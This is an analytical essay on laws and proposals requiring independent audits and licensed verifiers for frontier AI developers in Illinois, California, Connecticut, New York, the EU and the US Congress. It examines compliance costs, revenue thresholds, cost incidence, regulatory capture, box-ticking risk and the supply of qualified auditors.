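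Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting or software, the kind of conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had at Enron.

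Illinois auditors will check whether the developer followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it followed its own framework. They must describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but they don't have to test a model. The developer has to give them everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though it can make them read the material on its premises without taking notes.

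The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act entitles state officials to see only a redacted version, so they may struggle to judge the auditor's work. The audit is annual and not tied to any release, so it needn't delay one, but a company that releases a new model every two months would release about six between audits.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by testing them as an attacker would. It doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers can voluntarily sign to show compliance. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models too, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or they search and find nobody qualified. Developers can refuse to sign,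 as Meta did, and show compliance another way.

The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, which gives it some of the expertise it needs to question what developers report.

### Licences for private verifiers

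Requiring AI companies to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one, so some lawmakers want governments to license private auditors, usually called independent verification organisations. In the purest version of this idea, the government decides what the checks should achieve, competing organisations decide how to carry them out, and AI companies choose which organisation to use.

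California's SB 813 is the first state framework of this kind, according to its author's office and its sponsor, the campaign group Fathom. The governor approved it on 9 September, and it is now law as Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), although the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the bill had failed.

The bill had changed a great deal by then, which may explain the confusion. In an early version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Lawmakers removed that presumption, which would have given developers a strong reason to pay for certification but also made it harder for victims to win a case when the verifier had been careless.

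The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. A developer that hires one may pay market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. In a lawsuit, a completed audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for recognising verifiers and the procedures for suspending them. The text sets no deadline for approving a verifier, though Stan describes the 2028 date as a deadline for certifying them.

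Connecticut's pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030 with up to five approved verifiers, according to an April 2026 analysis of the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Each verifier proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Companies take part voluntarily, and the analysis doesn't specify who pays.

A company in the Connecticut pilot can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage of the kind the verifier checked for. It loses that right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction, and it can't use the evidence against the state's attorney general. Letting verifiers propose their own definitions of acceptable risk could produce better methods. It could also let companies choose the verifier with the most lenient definition, although the state must first approve each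 verifier's programme.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require some developers to undergo licensed verification. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee. According to BillTrack50, "large" developers would need an annual independent audit, and "very large" ones would also undergo continuing assessments by licensed verifiers. A Commerce Department official would license the verifiers, but developers would still hire them, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

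The bill's penalties are much heavier than those in the state laws. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, gives a maximum of $1 million per day for each violation of the bill's transparency and reporting rules, so a single violation that lasted a month could cost $30 million. In Illinois, a developer that fails to have an audit faces at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

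### What compliance costs

The official cost estimates for the EU AI Act mostly concern products, not frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it considered an average "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, worth about €170,000. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000 and that verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value.

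A company without a quality management system (a documented set of procedures for controlling its work) would pay much more. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it would cost about €71,400 a year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated that a business with €10 million in sales could face costs of up to €400,000, which would cut its profits by 40%.

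The think tank's figure is close to the highest set-up cost for a quality management system plus one year's maintenance, so it describes an expensive first year for a company that starts from nothing. A maker of medical devices would normally have such a system already, and any company would pay far less in the second year. The Commission's lower figures understate a newcomer's costs, because they cover one AI system and leave out most of what the company must spend before it can sell anything.

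The Commission made these estimates before European lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models, so they don't include the cost of evaluating frontier models. The Illinois law doesn't set a price for its audits. Brundage and colleagues give rough figures for frontier audits of $300,000 to $600,000 for the least demanding level and $1 million or more for the next, which are probably the best available guide.

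A developer just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue would spend 0.06% to 0.12% of its revenue on the cheaper audit, or 0.2% on a $1 million audit. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.002% on the $1 million audit. These figures exclude the developer's own staff time, but the audit would still be a minor expense even if staff time doubled the cost.

Developers also pay for part of the government's work. Illinois and New York both divide the cost of running their schemes among large developers "pro rata", without specifying the basis for the shares. Suppose a state's office costs $5 million a year and covers four developers with $50 billion in revenue each and one with $500 million. The smallest company would pay $1 million, as much as its audit costs, if the shares were equal, but about $12,500 if they were based on revenue.

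The size of the fines affects how thorough an audit a developer is willing to buy. A developer that ignored the Illinois requirement for three years could pay up to $7 million in fines, more than the $3 million cost of three annual audits at $1 million each. At $4 million each, the audits would cost $12 million, so a company that cared only about money might prefer the fines. In practice, it would probably buy a cheaper audit, which may satisfy the law.

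New York's RAISE Act originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, the same as in Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Why small companies need an exemption

Much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the size of the company. Auditors have to learn how the developer works, agree on access and write a report whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A $600,000 audit would cost a company with $5 million in sales 12% of its revenue, which could be more than its profit. If every developer had to buy an audit, some small companies would stop training models or sell to larger companies.

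A revenue threshold removes that problem but creates a sudden jump in what developers owe. Illinois requires a full audit from a developer with $501 million in revenue but none from one with $499 million. The jump is too small to make a company turn away sales, since even a $1 million audit costs less than a day's revenue at that size. Illinois also counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid the audit by splitting itself in two.

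The larger weakness is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything. It would still have to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents in Illinois, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor. New York's earlier definition of a large developer, which relied on computing, was better suited to such a company, but the amendment that lowered the fines replaced it with the $500 million revenue test.

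The FRONTIER Act would sort developers into several tiers. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, gives thresholds of $50 million for large developers and $5 billion in revenue for very large ones. According to BillTrack50, the tests combine revenue with spending on AI development. A spending test could cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue, unless the law also required high revenue.

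Tiers can keep the burden roughly proportional to a company's revenue. If continuing assessment cost $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on assessment. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend the same share on a $500,000 audit, but one with only $50 million would spend 1%. An earlier draft of the bill required licensed verification for developers above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Raising the threshold to $5 billion would spare medium-sized developers the most expensive checks.

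The American laws mostly don't cover companies that build products on other developers' models, but the EU's high-risk rules can, because those rules depend on what a product is used for. A five-person firm that sells software for screening job applicants may therefore face more demanding duties in Europe than a medium-sized model developer does in Illinois. The EU offers small firms some relief, including simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but they still have to show that their products meet the requirements.

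### Who ends up paying

A yearly audit fee doesn't rise when a company gains another customer, so it gives the company little reason to raise its prices. The owners therefore bear most of the cost at first, through lower profits or, at an unprofitable company, through the money they invest. Even if a developer with $500 million in revenue passed the whole cost of a $1 million audit on to its customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by only 4 cents.

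Customers are more likely to pay for checks on individual products. If every supplier of hiring software in Europe had to spend €9,000 to €14,500 on each €170,000 system, competition wouldn't stop them from raising prices, because their rivals would face the same cost. A supplier that sold one system to a hundred employers could divide the expense into amounts too small for them to notice, but one that built a separate system for each employer couldn't share it among them.

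Taxpayers bear part of the cost under all these laws. A profitable American company can normally deduct an audit fee from its taxable income, so at the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a $1 million audit costs the company $790,000 and the Treasury $210,000. Taxpayers also fund the European Commission's evaluations. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have let the state charge verifiers fees to cover its costs, but the final text does not. The money for writing the criteria will therefore come from California's general budget unless lawmakers find another source.

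All of these costs are small compared with the cost of delaying a valuable new model, about $2.7 million a day in the earlier example. A rule that made developers wait for an auditor's approval before each release would therefore cost far more than the annual Illinois audit, even if the auditor charged the same fee.

### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has dismissed Amodei's November proposals for slowing frontier development as "regulatory capture", in which an industry, or its leading companies, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A rule that costs every company $1 million can help a very large one by driving smaller competitors out of the market.

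Audit costs do little to support this objection. The American laws exempt the companies least able to pay, and an audit is a very small expense for the companies the laws cover. If anything, a developer with $400 million in revenue has a slight advantage over its larger competitors.

The objection is stronger when it concerns who writes the rules. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 in response to concerns from Anthropic, among others. The amendments clarified who is qualified to audit, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Each change could be a reasonable improvement, and Senate Republicans and a state agency had also raised concerns. But a company that already works with outside testers gains if the law requires the kind of audit it is used to.

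California faces the same problem with the working groups that will help write its criteria for verifiers. SB 813 requires the groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know how the systems work, and because their companies compete, they have some reason to object to a standard designed around one of them. But they also share an interest in standards that are cheap and easy to meet, so the independent members will need enough technical knowledge to challenge them.

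Amodei has also proposed making developers wait before they use a new model in research. This is harder to defend against Sacks's charge, because the wait would take time as well as money, and the leading companies might find that easier to bear. The wait could still be a good idea, since a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and also make the public safer.

### Box-ticking

An audit can confirm that a company followed its procedures without showing that its models are safe. This could happen under the Illinois law because developers write their own frameworks. If a company promises to run ten specific tests and completes nine, its auditor must consider whether to report a material departure, while a company that promises only to "test as appropriate" can pass with far less work. A careless auditor could encourage vague promises because they are easier to certify.

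The law offers some protection. Auditors have to assess internal controls in detail, explain their methods and sign the report. Developers can't make false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes these duties seriously can expose a framework that nobody in the company follows, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

Fathom wants to prevent box-ticking by licensing verifiers and judging them by results. In a press release carried by Webull, it praises the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers compete to improve their methods and letting the government revoke the licence of one whose work proves inadequate. This should work well for common failures, but it is a weak deterrent for catastrophes because a careless verifier may never be found out. If a developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, even a careless verifier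 has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

Governments could instead recheck a random sample of audits, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. A regulator would need full access to the evidence, and the redactions allowed in Illinois could prevent that.

### Are there enough auditors?

Few people are qualified to do these audits, and the Illinois law excludes those with a financial interest in the developer. Whether there are enough auditors depends on how thorough the audits have to be. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. If ten developers each needed an audit of that size every year, only about six full-time people could do them all.

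Continuous assessment would need far more people. If five very large developers each needed a permanent team of 20, the teams would total 100 specialists, a large share of the few hundred who now assess frontier AI in non-profits and government institutes. Salaries would rise, and governments might lose the staff they need to check the auditors' work.

A legal requirement can also enlarge the pool of auditors. An accounting firm has little reason to train AI specialists for work that may never come, but it has more reason if the law guarantees demand every year. The Illinois law lets auditors contract with outside experts, so a firm wouldn't need to employ every specialist itself. The audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028, a year after the law takes effect, which gives auditors time to prepare. PolicyRisk's summary indicates that the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability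 Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, monitor whether there are enough verifiers.

The EU's code excuses developers who can't find a qualified evaluator after a genuine search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The exemption keeps a shortage of testers from blocking a release. But it could also reward developers for offering low pay or too little access, because they can go ahead without testers if everyone turns the offer down.
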